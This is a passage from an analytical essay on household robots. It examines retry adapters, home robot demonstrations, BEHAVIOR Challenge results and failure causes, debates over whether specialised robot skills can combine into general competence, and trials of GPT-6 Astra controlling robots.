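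More importantly for the dinner task, the team trained a separate policy for each task on 200 recordings of it. With that training, the robot succeeded at these known tasks a little more than half the time, but the trials don't show how it would handle a cucumber in somebody else's kitchen.

### A second attempt at the coffee filter

The team's robot also makes pour-over coffee. It takes about four minutes per cup and has made more than a hundred cups, though that total doesn't show how often it fails. To pass Wozniak's test, it would also have to make coffee in a stranger's house.

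The more useful experiment looked at what happens after the robot misses its grip on the filter. If it tries again, the cameras show almost the same scene, so the policy tends to produce almost the same movement and miss again. The researchers added a small network, called an adapter, that uses a record of the failed attempt to adjust the next movement. They trained the adapter on recordings of corrections and left the main policy unchanged. Each figure below comes from 100 attempts after a failed grasp.

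| Step | Plain retry | Retry with the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the filter from its rack and setting it on the cup | 14% | 94% |
| Removing the filter and putting it in a container | 8% | 82% |

The success rate of retries matters a great deal in a long job. The machine in the earlier calculation has a 5% chance of failing at each of its 60 steps and detects 90% of its failures. It would complete about 7% of its dinners if its retries worked 14% of the time, and about 63% if they worked 94% of the time.

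No one has shown that retries help this much across kitchen tasks. The two coffee steps are narrow tasks, and the researchers had recordings of how to correct mistakes in them. The robot also returned to an earlier position before each new attempt, which works because a missed grasp usually leaves a filter intact, though it may break an egg.

### Robots in homes and on film

Several companies have put robots into homes or home-like settings. In June 2026, a Chinese robot called the SeeLight S1 picked up bread, heated fried chicken in a microwave and served them as breakfast in under eight minutes, according to *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026). Zhu Zheng, head of the SeeLight brand, said the robot planned its own steps without a script.

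The breakfast took place in a model apartment in Wuhan, where the robots had learned their chores in less than a month. That is fast, but they were working in a kitchen they had trained in. Microwaving ready-cooked chicken also avoids most of the difficulties of cooking, since the robot needs no knife or hob and the microwave switches itself off. The makers said a first batch of 100 robots had entered household testing, and they planned to open trials to more varied homes, including some with children, later in the year.

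Shen and Du also report complaints from people who had tried robot housekeeping services, but don't say which robots the services used. Tidying four books could take more than five minutes and folding one garment more than ten, and a robot sometimes spilled water when it reached for a mug. At 75 seconds per object, the rate implied by five minutes for four books, moving 40 ingredients, pans and plates would take 50 minutes, not counting any chopping or stirring.

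UniX AI, another Chinese company, claims it was the first to deploy a mass-produced humanoid in a real home. According to R&D World, the company said its robot, Panther, had made beds, prepared breakfast and cleaned in ordinary homes "without staging or scripting". This doesn't rule out teleoperation. Some companies, including 1X, acknowledge that their household robots depend on it. Owners of 1X's NEO have to give remote access to their private rooms.

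UniX's Panther robot is 1.6 metres tall and moves on wheels, and its body can rise by 80 centimetres to reach high shelves. In the promotional video, it fries an egg with a plastic spatula and cleans a toilet with a brush, according to Live Science's *This humanoid robot does all your housework for you*. At the end, it washes its grippers in the sink and dries them on a bath towel. The video can't show how often Panther succeeds at these tasks, but UniX has started commercial deliveries, so buyers may soon be able to report success rates.

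The most impressive cooking video came from Tau Robotics, an American company that hires out humanoid cleaners. Its founder, Alexander Koch, posted it on 16 November 2026. In it, a robot unpacks bags, prepares the ingredients, cooks a burger, assembles it with cheese and lettuce, and tidies up. The video is uncut and labelled as running at four times normal speed.

The robot also had human help. Edwards (2026) reports in *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* that, according to Koch, a remote operator guides the robot's control systems at different levels. The film is therefore good evidence that the robot's arms and grippers can make a burger when a person supplies some of the judgement. It is much weaker evidence about the policy, because "different levels" could mean anything from telling the robot when to flip the burger to moving the spatula. Either would be an intervention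 under the dinner rules.

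## What tests of complete household tasks show

Most of the robots described so far did single jobs, such as peeling a cucumber or removing a coffee filter. The BEHAVIOR competition, discussed earlier, tests whole household tasks, in which one mistake can spoil everything after it. It runs in a simulator, so teams can afford far more attempts than they could with real robots. Larchenko and colleagues paid about $300 for an evaluation of 1,000 attempts.

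### A hundred tasks in seven houses

The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) set 100 tasks in seven simulated houses. They range from turning on a radio to making a pizza, and many require the robot to search several rooms and handle many objects. The robot is a simulated Galaxea R1 Pro, which has a wheeled base, a torso that bends, two arms with two-fingered grippers, and cameras on its head and wrists.

The organisers write each goal as a list of conditions that software can check. For putting away food, the conditions might be that each jar is inside the cupboard and the door is shut.

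For each task, people steered the simulated robot through 200 demonstrations, for a total of 20,000 recordings and about 1,950 hours. The average demonstration lasts just under six minutes, so the 1.5-times limit typically gives a policy just under nine minutes. This limit is less strict than it sounds, because the demonstrators were controlling a robot, which is presumably much slower than doing the task by hand.

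The test uses new cases of the same tasks, with the objects starting in different places. Ten cases per task are public, and teams can run their systems on them as often as they like. The organisers keep 20 more per task hidden and run only the top few entries on them, with one attempt per case. A leading team's final score is therefore based on 2,000 attempts, far more than in most trials of real robots.

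### A year of progress

The 2025 figures below come from the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025), and the 2026 figures come from the official results that He and colleagues reproduce. All scores are for hidden test cases.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 100 |
| Simulated houses | 3 | 7 |
| Time limit, compared with the average demonstration | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Hidden cases per task | 10 | 20 |
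| Winner's Q-score | 0.260 | 0.683 |
| Winner's full-task success rate | 12.4% | 48.2% |
| Second place's Q-score | 0.251 | 0.615 |
| Second place's full-task success rate | 11.4% | 41.2% |

The best system in 2025 completed about one attempt in eight, and the best in 2026 completed almost half. A team called The North Star won in 2026. A team of the same name, from Huawei, came fourth in 2025 with 7.6%.

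The two years' results are not strictly comparable, because half of the 2026 tasks were new, the time limit was shorter, and the organisers had updated the simulator. The new tasks may also have been a little easier, since on the public cases He and colleagues' system completed 43.8% of its attempts at them, compared with 38.1% at the 50 old ones.

The 50 old tasks allow a fairer comparison. The 2025 winner completed 11.2% of the public cases on them. He and colleagues' 38.1% is more than three times as high, and they had less time for each attempt. Changes in the test can hardly explain such a large difference.

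Larchenko and colleagues, who won in 2025, entered again with an improved version of the same policy. Its Q-score on the 50 old tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371, a much smaller gain than the leaders made, so most of the leaders' extra gain probably came from different methods. According to He and colleagues, their scores improved substantially when they switched from a VLA to a world action model.

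### Cooking tasks one by one

The average over 100 tasks includes a lot of tidying, so the next table shows two systems' results on some of the tasks closest to making dinner, using the public cases. A2-MEAS, the complete system from *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, came fourth. It adds a language model to the A2-WLA policy to diagnose mistakes. The other system, by He and colleagues, came second. They ran it three times on each case, so it has 30 attempts per task.

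| Task | A2-MEAS | Second-placed system |
|---|---|---|
| Make microwave popcorn | 10/10 | 29/30 |
| Cook hot dogs | 10/10 | 26/30 |
| Cook a frozen pie | 7/10 | 22/30 |
| Cook a brisket | 7/10 | 18/30 |
| Cook cabbage | 3/10 | 9/30 |
| Cook broccolini | 2/10 | 15/30 |
| Cook bacon | 2/10 | 5/30 |
| Make pizza | 0/10 | 0/30 |
| Halve an egg | 3/10 | 10/30 |
| Carry in groceries | 6/10 | 19/30 |
| Set the table | 3/10 | 7/30 |

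Systems have come close to solving the simplest cooking tasks in this simulator, but they almost always fail at others in the same kitchens. A2-MEAS failed all ten attempts at Brussels sprouts. The second-placed system chopped an onion in 14 of 30 attempts and sliced vegetables in 12 of 30.

The difference may be partly due to how much each task requires. The partial scores are consistent with one goal condition for popcorn, seven for bacon and eleven for broccolini, and each extra condition is another chance to fail. But the number of conditions can't be the whole explanation, because the scores for cabbage suggest it has only a few, and the second-placed system did worse on cabbage than on broccolini.

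A2-MEAS succeeded once in ten attempts at setting up a coffee station in the kitchen, which is only the preparation for Wozniak's test. The second-placed system succeeded once in 30.

A real dinner also combines several of these tasks. If the second-placed system had to carry in the groceries, chop an onion, cook cabbage and set the table, and its chances at each were independent, it would complete all four about 2% of the time. Even this estimate assumes that each task starts from a state like those in its demonstrations, regardless of how the previous task left things.

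### The bacon on the lower shelf

Larchenko and colleagues' policy became significantly worse on only one old task, cooking bacon. Its Q-score on that task fell from 0.757 in 2025 to 0 in 2026, even though the policy had trained for longer and improved on average.

A likely cause was the position of the bacon tray in the fridge. In seven of the ten public cases, the tray was on the lower shelf, about 41 cm below where it had been in all 199 training demonstrations that were checked. A person would have little trouble finding the bacon on a different shelf, but the policy may have learned to reach to a particular height instead of locating the tray.

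The shelf can't fully explain the failures, because the policy also scored zero in the other three cases. The task was possible, since both systems in the table above sometimes cooked the bacon. Still, the example shows that 200 demonstrations can include many small variations in how people move without ever varying something as ordinary as the shelf. In the friend's house, the couple's machine would have to cope with an unfamiliar fridge and with food wherever the owner left it.

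### Nearly finished tasks

A policy can repeatedly satisfy most of a task's conditions without completing the task. When storing food, A2-MEAS had a Q-score of 0.838 but completed only one attempt in ten. It had a Q-score of 0.65 for assembling gift baskets but never completed the task. Its Q-score was above zero on ten of the 12 tasks it never completed.

A2-MEAS was also inconsistent. It completed 88 of the 100 tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only 11 every time. A household could therefore rely on it for very few of the tasks it can do. Even ten successes in ten attempts are weak evidence of high reliability, as calculated earlier.

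### Public and hidden cases

Teams can study the public cases and adjust their systems until the scores improve, so scores on hidden cases are better evidence of how a system handles a new case. A2-MEAS had a Q-score of 0.641 and a success rate of 45.4% on public cases, but 0.498 and 32.1% on hidden ones.

However, these results come from different versions. The version tested on the public cases used a language model with 27 billion parameters to diagnose mistakes. The official test machine had too little memory for that model, so the team submitted one with 2 billion parameters, which sometimes interrupted the robot unnecessarily.

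The smaller language model can't account for the whole drop. Without a language model, the team's policies completed 40.6% of the public cases, while a separate entry using A2-WLA alone completed 31.0% of the hidden ones. That is a gap of almost ten percentage points, although the two may have had different settings. Another possible cause is that the team selected its public results from larger batches of evaluations, which may have favoured good runs.

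Scores do not always fall on hidden cases. The system built by He and colleagues completed 40.9% of the public cases and 41.2% of the hidden ones, although they had used public results to choose their settings. The version they submitted was slightly more complicated than the one they tested in public. In 2025, the winner's Q-score was also almost the same on both sets, while The North Star's dropped from 0.170 to 0.120. Without a hidden score, a reader can't tell whether a public one is inflated, and Larchenko and colleagues' ninth-placed entry has only a public score, a success rate of 27.3% that they measured themselves.

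### The best of many attempts

He and colleagues also took the best result for each case from their earlier evaluations, which raised the success rate from 40.9% to 79.5%. They call this an optimistic upper bound and take it as a sign that the system can produce strong results but not yet consistently.

Luck alone would produce much of that increase. A system with a 41% chance of success on every case will succeed at least once in three independent attempts about 79% of the time. He and colleagues drew on more than three evaluations, with different settings, and still found no success in about one case in five. Some cases were evidently too hard for every version they tried, while success on others depended on luck or the right settings.

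The rules forbid submitting results chosen this way. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) requires one evaluation of the final policy, with a single attempt per case. It also hid the leaderboard during the last week so teams could not keep submitting to see which entry scored best.

The higher figure would seldom apply in a home. A simulator can restart a failed attempt within seconds, but retrying a real dinner may require another packet of bacon.

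### Why the robots fail

Larchenko and colleagues watched their policy attempt ten tasks from both years and recorded why it failed. Its full-task success rate on these tasks rose from 20% to 36%. When an attempt failed for several reasons, they divided it equally among those reasons, which is why the results include fractions.

| Cause of failure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterity, usually inaccurate picking up or placing | 29.8 | 32.2 |
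| Doing things in the wrong order | 13.0 | 6.7 |
| Robot fell over | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Robot got stuck | 2.8 | 0 |

Errors in the order of steps fell by about half. The team traced many of the earlier errors to recordings in which the person kept moving after finishing the task. A policy trained on those last few seconds often learned to stop before it had finished. In 2026 the team trimmed those seconds from the recordings and divided the tasks into more meaningful stages, but did not test how much each change helped.

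Dexterity failures remained about as common, but their share of all failures grew from a little over a third to about half, assuming the team reviewed ten attempts per task each year. The policy's grip may still have improved, because a policy that no longer falls over on the way to the fridge has more chances to drop food once it gets there. The team also thought that the 2026 policy recovered better from dropped objects, although its training included no examples of recovery.

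Some of the remaining errors would matter a great deal in a kitchen. One type occurs when the task needs a step that isn't obvious from the immediate situation, such as putting down a knife held by the blade and picking it up by the handle. Another occurs when the robot misses an earlier step and reaches a closed fridge with both hands full. A person would put something down without thinking, but a policy that wasn't trained on this situation may not be able to continue.

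More demonstrations help less with such situations than their number suggests, because people do the same task in different orders. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* counted 30 recordings in which somebody put a drill into a toolbox. The two steps before it occurred in 16 different combinations, each recorded between one and five times. A policy may therefore be trained on many examples of a movement but very few in which the movement follows a particular mistake or change of plan.

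Other failures cannot be fixed by trying again. In one attempt to can food, the pieces A2-MEAS had cut scattered into the sink and were still there when the attempt ended about ten minutes later.

### What the simulator leaves out

BEHAVIOR includes liquids, sliced food and appliances that switch on and off, so it tests more of cooking than a task with blocks on a table would. But it checks only the state of objects, so it can establish that an onion is in pieces but not whether the pieces are the right size for a sauce or whether the finished dish tastes good. The tasks are also simulated, so a slip of the knife can't injure anyone.

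The simulation also lets policies use unrealistically accurate depth images, which record how far away each point is. Larchenko and colleagues checked 3,598 positions calculated from these images, and the largest error was about a thousandth of a millimetre. Real depth cameras are far less precise, and steam or a shiny saucepan can make them worse. However, the simulated robot has no sense of touch, which a real one could have.

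The rules on time are even more lenient, because the simulator can wait while a policy calculates its next movement. They allow one second of computing, including the simulator's own, for each thirtieth of a second in the simulated house. For the longest task, that amounts to almost 11 hours of computing for about 22 minutes of simulated work. On 60 tasks, the successful attempts by He and colleagues' robot averaged 211 seconds in simulated time with their fastest method, compared with 313 for the human demonstrations. These simulated times don't show how long a person in a real kitchen would have waited.

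The competition also tests little of what makes the friend's house difficult. Every task has its own demonstrations in the house where the test takes place, and 17 of the 100 tasks start in the same kitchen. Larchenko and colleagues' policy receives a code for one of the 100 tasks rather than an instruction, so it could not interpret a request for dinner without sesame.

RoboCasa365, a separate simulated benchmark, addresses the lack of variety more directly, with 365 everyday tasks spread over 2,500 kitchens. Some tasks require a single skill and others combine several. With that many kitchens, a policy is much less likely to succeed by learning the height of one fridge shelf.

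## Whether separate systems can add up to general competence

The best BEHAVIOR system completes almost half of its attempts at 100 household tasks, but people first had to record 200 demonstrations of each task. Sceptics argue that adding tasks this way, one model at a time, cannot cover everything people do.

### One model for every task

The argument has four premises:

1. People do very many kinds of task, most of them rarely.
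2. Each task needs its own data, engineering and testing.
3. Somebody has to join the tasks together.
4. New tasks keep appearing.

Official statistics support the first premise. For the American Time Use Survey, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics asks people what they did the previous day and sorts their answers into more than 400 activities. A typical diary has around 20 entries, so the average activity can appear in at most about one diary in 20. Sleeping and eating appear in nearly all diaries, so most activities appear in far fewer than one in 20.

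Even 400 is a low count for a robot builder. The survey would put all the couple's cooking under "food and drink preparation", whereas BEHAVIOR counts bacon, cabbage and broccolini as three tasks. There is no correct number, because the count depends on how much being able to cook bacon helps a machine cook cabbage. I use 10,000 tasks below as a round figure.

The 200 BEHAVIOR demonstrations of a task last about 19.5 hours in total, so 10,000 tasks at the same rate would need about 195,000 hours of demonstrations. Joining the tasks is a separate problem. If any of n systems might have to take over from any other, there are n(n − 1) possible ordered handoffs.

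| Separate systems | Hours of demonstrations | Possible ordered handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 195 | 90 |
| 100 | 1,950 | 9,900 |
| 10,000 | 195,000 | 99,990,000 |

Recording 195,000 hours is less daunting than it sounds. About 100 people could do it in a year of full-time work, and at $30 an hour their wages would total about $6 million. General Motors spent more than a thousand times as much on Cruise.

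But 19.5 hours per task is far too low for a machine that has to work in other people's homes. It leaves out the time spent resetting the kitchen between recordings. It also covers demonstrations in only one simulated house, and even the best systems fail more than half the time with that much data. Recording every task as thoroughly in 100 real kitchens would take 19.5 million hours and cost nearly $600 million in wages.

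Testing would take longer than the original recording. As calculated earlier, a claim of 99% reliability needs about 300 attempts without a failure. For 10,000 tasks, that is three million attempts, or nearly 300,000 hours if each takes as long as the average BEHAVIOR demonstration. The builders would have to repeat many of the tests whenever they changed a model.

The handoff figures, by contrast, are far too high, because many pairs of tasks, such as cleaning a trumpet and cooking cabbage, don't need a smooth transition between them. Still, the number of handoffs that matter will probably grow faster than the number of systems, because a useful new skill has to work before and after many of the old ones.

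Even if the builders finished the list, new tasks would keep appearing. Few homes had an air fryer before 2010, and a model trained on the kitchens of that time would have had no examples of one.

### Two ways the argument can fail

The second premise is the weakest. If skills carry over from one task to another, each new task takes less training. A robot that can already open drawers, hold a knife and pour might need only a tenth of the usual demonstrations to learn a new dish. At that rate, 10,000 tasks would take 19,500 hours.

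There is some evidence that separate systems can add up to general competence. In *Alignment Drives Reuse*, Wang, Yang and Zhou (2026) built a shared library of robot skills, written as computer programs, without using demonstrations. A language model combines the skills to do a task. A skill such as picking something up uses general actions like setting the gripper's opening. A small adapter for each robot translates these actions into that robot's commands. After each batch of attempts, another language model looks for the causes of failures and proposes changes to the shared code. A change meant to raise success rates goes into the library only if at least one of the checked tasks improves and none gets worse.

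The library learned from 180 simulated tasks on six kinds of robot, with 15 attempts per task for each language model tested. Between the first and third rounds of learning, success on unfamiliar scenes and tasks rose by 9 to 28 percentage points on one benchmark. On RoboCasa365, the benchmark with 2,500 kitchens, it rose by 3.1 to 14.4 points, depending on the language model. The finished library also worked on four kinds of robot not used in its development. Wang and colleagues' results are evidence that practice on some tasks can help with others, though the gains were smallest in the kitchens.

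The argument is also weaker if a few tasks make up most of what people want. Suppose the 10,000 tasks follow a common statistical pattern in which the second most frequent task comes up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The top 100 tasks would then account for 53% of all requests, and the top 1,000 for 76%. A company could build a good business on a few common tasks. Driving is one of them, which helps explain why it was worth spending billions of dollars on a system that does nothing else.

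However, a machine that can handle most requests may still fall short on most days. If a household made ten independent requests a day, a machine that could do the top 1,000 tasks would handle all ten only about one day in 14, and the family would have to do something themselves on the other 13. Concentrated demand is a good reason to expect useful specialised machines, but it is a weak reply to a claim about autonomy over an open range of tasks.

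### General competence as a collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler thinks that AI could become generally capable as a growing collection of services that each do a limited job. Similarly, a hospital can perform surgery, feed 1,000 people and do its own accounts, although nobody who works there can do all three.

On his account, the collection is general because it can extend itself. It includes services that develop new services, so people don't have to build every one. When somebody asks for something that no existing service can do, the development services could gather data, train a model, test it and add it to the collection. Drexler would therefore accept that new tasks keep appearing, but deny that each one needs a new project by human engineers.

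This reply is strong for work on a computer, where a development service can run thousands of trials overnight. It is weaker for cooking, where a person or machine has to handle real food and each trial lasts as long as the food takes to cook. Simulation helps only as far as its results carry over to a real kitchen. Anyone who makes this reply also grants part of the sceptics' case, since a fixed set of separate models would still meet tasks it couldn't do, and a collection that readily builds whatever it lacks is close to being a generalist system itself.

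The modern version of Drexler's idea is an orchestrator that calls specialised tools. For the couple's dinner, a language model could choose the dish, pass a shopping list to a buying agent, call a driverless car and then send instructions to a kitchen robot. This seems to avoid the 9,900 handoffs, since 100 systems need only 100 connections if each one connects only to the orchestrator.

An orchestrator can solve the problem of sharing information between separate systems. Any program that can read a shopping list can use it, and the orchestrator can include the sesame allergy in every instruction it sends. But a kitchen robot also has to work from the physical situation left by the previous step. Even if it is correctly told that the pan is on the hob, the pan may not be ready for the next skill.

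### When one skill ends and the next begins

Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, tested this in BEHAVIOR's simulator. They trained a small library of robot skills, such as moving to an object, picking it up and opening a door. An orchestrator called the skills in order, and a vision-language model checked the robot's camera images every 200 simulation steps to decide whether to continue, try again or change the plan.

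The skills worked well when tested separately. Starting from situations taken from human demonstrations, the robot picked things up in 28 of 29 trials, opened doors in all seven and reached its target in 27 of 35. Overall, it succeeded in 90 of 104 trials, or 87%.

When the orchestrator ran the same skills one after another, the robot almost never finished a task. Over 30 attempts at ten tasks, it completed an average of 19.5% of the planned steps. With an 87% success rate at each step, the robot would on average have completed about 42% of a 13-step plan before its first failure. It completed only about 10% of the 13-step plan for cooking hot dogs, even though the orchestrator allowed it to retry.

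The difference was in the starting positions. A demonstration of walking to a can ends with the can within easy reach, but when the robot makes its own attempt, it may stop where it can see the can but not grasp it. It may also open a door and lose sight of what it needs next. Each skill had roughly completed the step the orchestrator assigned, but left the robot in a situation unlike any in the next skill's training data. When the researchers changed the checker to require that an object be within arm's reach, it detected 12 more of these failures and the robot managed to turn on the radio, but most of the failures remained.

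Rui and colleagues call these results preliminary. They made only three attempts at each task, and one person scored progress against a single plan, giving no credit for other sensible ways to do the job. The failures occurred even though the skills came from the same base model. Systems built by separate teams would presumably fit together less well, which makes the result more worrying for an orchestrator.

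One remedy is to train each skill on what the previous one leaves behind. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) describes how to do this in a simulator:

1. Train the first skill from the task's normal starting positions.
2. Run it many times and save the exact state of the simulation whenever it succeeds.
3. Train the second skill from a random selection of those saved states.
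4. Repeat for every later skill.

The second skill then learns to handle awkward starting positions before it is used for real. But the method prepares a skill to follow one particular skill, so a skill that might follow 20 others needs saved states from all 20. Also, in a real kitchen, nobody can restore a half-cooked sauce to the state it was in a minute ago.

A policy trained on whole tasks can learn from demonstrations that include the transitions between skills. The A2-WLA team emphasized these transitions by giving recordings within two seconds of a change of skill five times the usual weight in training. Better orchestration can help too. He and colleagues cite RoboHarness, in which an agent built on GPT-5.5 coordinates a learned policy and a conventional movement planner, with a memory designed to help one take over from the other. It completed 43.3% of its attempts at six BEHAVIOR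 tasks. Its developers chose those six, so the figure is weak evidence about the other 94, but it is far above the simpler orchestrator's near-zero success rate.

The orchestrator may need to do more than send instructions. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) compared several ways of combining GPT-6 Astra with π0.5 on RoboDojo, a benchmark that includes many precise movements. A joint research team published the report on the website of SenseNova, the Chinese company SenseTime's family of AI models. A "knowledge package" here is a set of notes, examples and code that Astra prepares from demonstrations before the test.

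| Who controls the robot | Success rate | Astra's tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | none |
| Astra sets subgoals and π0.5 carries them out | 5.8% | 0.4 |
| Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 |
| Astra reviews π0.5's movements one at a time | 23.6% | 7.7 |
| Astra reviews π0.5's movements four at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 |
| Astra alone, with a knowledge package | 29.7% | 9.6 |
| Astra reviews π0.5's movements, with a knowledge package | 54.2% | 19.3 |

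Giving the specialised policy instructions worked no better than letting it run without them. The combination became useful only when Astra could change or reject each movement before the robot made it. This supports the idea that a general model and a specialised one can do more together than either can alone, but the general model had to supervise the work closely, which is a much larger job than calling the right tool.

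### Shared and specialised policies

Another way to test the sceptical argument is to check whether a policy gets better or worse when it has to do more tasks. Two teams in the 2026 BEHAVIOR competition compared a shared policy with more specialised versions of it. Their results are all for public test cases.

| Comparison | Shared policy | Specialised versions |
|---|---|---|
| A2-WLA, 50 tasks, Q-score | 0.452 | 0.576 |
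| A2-WLA, 100 tasks, Q-score | 0.460 | 0.604 |
| A2-WLA, 100 tasks, full-task success | 27.2% | 40.6% |
| He and colleagues, 100 tasks, Q-score | 0.434 | 0.494 |
| He and colleagues, 100 tasks, full-task success | 21.3% | 26.9% |

Specialisation helped both teams, but the comparison for A2-WLA probably exaggerates the benefit. According to *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, the team chose a model and settings for each task in the 100-task comparison. With only ten cases per task, some of the chosen models will have looked best by luck, and the selection of public results mentioned earlier may have added to the exaggeration. A2-WLA's Q-score on the hidden cases was 0.495, well below 0.604.

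He and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison. They trained one base policy on all 100 tasks and then added 17 adapters, each covering five or six tasks. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes what the policy does without altering the base. The average score rose in 14 of the 17 groups and fell in three. Training the base took about 7,100 GPU hours and training the adapters took another 6,400, so some of the gain may have come from more training.

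They put tasks that start in the same room into different groups, rather than grouping similar tasks together. The robot's first view is much the same whether it has to chop an onion or cook bacon, so a policy trained on both may start the wrong one. Because 17 of the tasks start in the same kitchen, they needed at least 17 groups. A real kitchen is the starting point for hundreds of tasks, so the same rule would require hundreds of adapters. A policy that reliably followed instructions would need none for this purpose.

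They also trained four adapters for movements that many tasks share: picking up, placing, opening and closing. Specialising by movement scales much better, since a household may want thousands of different tasks done but most of them involve opening, closing and moving objects. Their tests don't isolate how much these four adapters contributed.

Larchenko and colleagues provide some evidence for broader policies. Their winning entry in 2025 used four models to cover 50 tasks. In 2026 they used one model for 100 tasks, and it did better on the original 50 than the four had. But the new model was also trained for longer, with several technical improvements and fixes for old bugs. They used a single model partly because they couldn't afford to train several, so they don't know whether four new models would have done even better. Doubling the number of tasks did not, however, prevent the policy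 from improving.

Training on many tasks may also help a robot recover from its own mistakes. In 2025, the team's single-task policies never tried to recover from an error, while the policy trained on many tasks made a few hesitant attempts. The 2026 policy tried more often and with less hesitation, although none of its demonstrations were meant to teach recovery. In one attempt, it dropped a beetroot, picked it up and carried on. In another, it had put down a rubbish bin too early, so it skipped the usual step of picking the bin up and dropped the can straight in. This is probably because a movement that corrects an error in one task is an ordinary step in another.

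This would matter if it held generally, because in the earlier calculation the ability to notice and correct mistakes raised a machine's chance of completing dinner from 5% to 65%. But the team reports what it saw in recordings and gives no count of recoveries. The longer training could also be responsible.

These results don't strongly support either side of the argument. The specialised versions did better, but they were built on broad policies rather than trained as separate models from scratch. The best design at present seems to be a general base with some specialised additions. Whether that design can scale to 10,000 tasks depends on whether each new task needs its own addition.

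### GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller

A general model can also control the robot itself. GPT-6 Astra is a language model that can write software and solve mathematical problems. In Larchenko and colleagues' system, the model writes short programs that use three tools. One returns camera images, another gives the position of anything in them, and the third moves the robot towards a goal, such as a position for the gripper. Ordinary control software works out the joint movements.

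Astra first practised each task in a simulated scene that was not part of the test. It listed the difficult parts, saved the scene just before one of them and tried that part. If it failed several times, it studied two or three human demonstrations, changed its method, restored the scene and tried again. When something worked, it wrote down the exact commands. Finally, it attempted the whole task from the beginning and wrote instructions for a later copy of itself. These notes and the whole conversation made up the frozen copy from which every test attempt began.

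The team practised 27 tasks in this way and used Astra for 14. On those 14, Astra did much better than the learned policy, even though the policy had been trained on 200 demonstrations of each task and Astra's weights had not been changed. Astra had a Q-score of 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the policy. At installing smoke detectors, Astra scored 1.0 and the policy 0.10. The gap would be smaller on a fair sample of tasks, because the team picked ones on which the policy was weak and, in many cases, Astra had already done better.

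It was very slow. An attempt typically took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the simulated action, and cost tens of dollars. The simulator paused while Astra computed, but garlic in the couple's kitchen would keep cooking. Four attempts in a row would take two and a half hours, and the couple's machine has two hours to cook dinner.

The team also tried using Astra only in emergencies, which would be cheaper. A second language model watched the learned policy and called Astra for a short rescue whenever the robot seemed stuck. The team found no improvement that it could attribute to the rescues. On two tasks that involve attaching parts, this system scored zero in all eight attempts. It failed because Astra handed control back after each rescue to a policy that couldn't do the precise step, and an orchestrator can't make up for a missing skill by choosing a better moment to call the policy.

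The SenseNova report tested Astra on all 100 BEHAVIOR tasks, which avoids selecting favourable ones. Astra completed 37%, according to He and colleagues. With one attempt per task, a true rate from about 28% to 47% would fit that result. That range includes the second-placed system's 41%, which took months of computing and thousands of hours of robot recordings. Astra also had access to those recordings when it prepared its knowledge packages. At the report's rough price of a dollar per million tokens, the 70 million tokens mentioned earlier would cost about $70 per task.

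The packages raised Astra's success rate from 70.8% to 90.8% on four tasks with a humanoid robot, but they do not transfer well to other tasks. Most of what they contain applies to one task, and they help less as the test differs more from the demonstrations. In RoboDojo, Astra did worst on the group of tasks that had no demonstrations of their own and relied on a package prepared from the other groups.

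*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also describes trials on eight real robots, in which Astra had no demonstrations or practice. People gave it basic written information, such as where the cameras were and how far the joints could move, and in some cases advice on the task.

| Task on real robots | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth (one robot) | 2 of 4 |
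| Searching for things with a mobile robot | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 |

The range is impressive for one model, and some of its behaviour looked resourceful. When Astra was trying to put a flower in a vase, the camera on the arm holding the stem did not show the top of the vase, so Astra moved the robot's other arm until that arm's camera had a clear view. People who steer robots seldom demonstrate this because they can see the vase themselves. But many kitchen tasks are more like inserting a plug than moving a block, and mistakes there have consequences. In simulation, Astra often succeeded by retrying well past the normal limit, but on real robots, motors overheated and collisions stopped the trial.

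### How much practice a general system may need

Whether these results make Astra a general robot controller depends partly on what counts as general. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), the AI researcher who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. Skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence by itself, since a builder can usually improve a system's skill with extra training data or hand-written rules.

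Suppose two cooks make equally good brisket, but one learned by watching somebody else make it once and the other took 200 lessons. Someone who only eats the brisket can't tell them apart, but the first cook will probably be more useful when the menu changes. Similarly, BEHAVIOR scores alone can't settle whether a system is intelligent in Chollet's sense. Like the second cook, each learned policy had 200 lessons in every task.

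Astra needed less than that in one respect, because it closely studied only two or three demonstrations at a time during practice. It also wrote its own notes, and no engineer retrained it between tasks. Human cooks practise new dishes too, and we don't conclude from this that they lack general intelligence. When Larchenko and colleagues tested Astra in rearranged scenes after practice, it succeeded on 8 of 17 first attempts using only its notes, so it had learned more than a fixed series of movements.

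Astra, however, practised with help that no cook has. It could restore the scene after a mistake and check which goal conditions it had met. It began with whatever it had learned from an enormous amount of text and images, which would count against it under Chollet's definition. It also practised each task separately. I would therefore call Astra a generalist system that still needs task-specific preparation to control a robot well. That preparation takes hours of computing instead of a new engineering project, which is a large improvement on building one model per task, but the amount of preparation still grows with the number of tasks.

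At the SenseNova report's rate, preparing and attempting 10,000 tasks once each would cost about $700,000 and take some 67,000 hours, though many of the tasks could run at the same time. That is affordable, but it assumes that somebody has already recorded the demonstrations, and most of the tasks would still fail.

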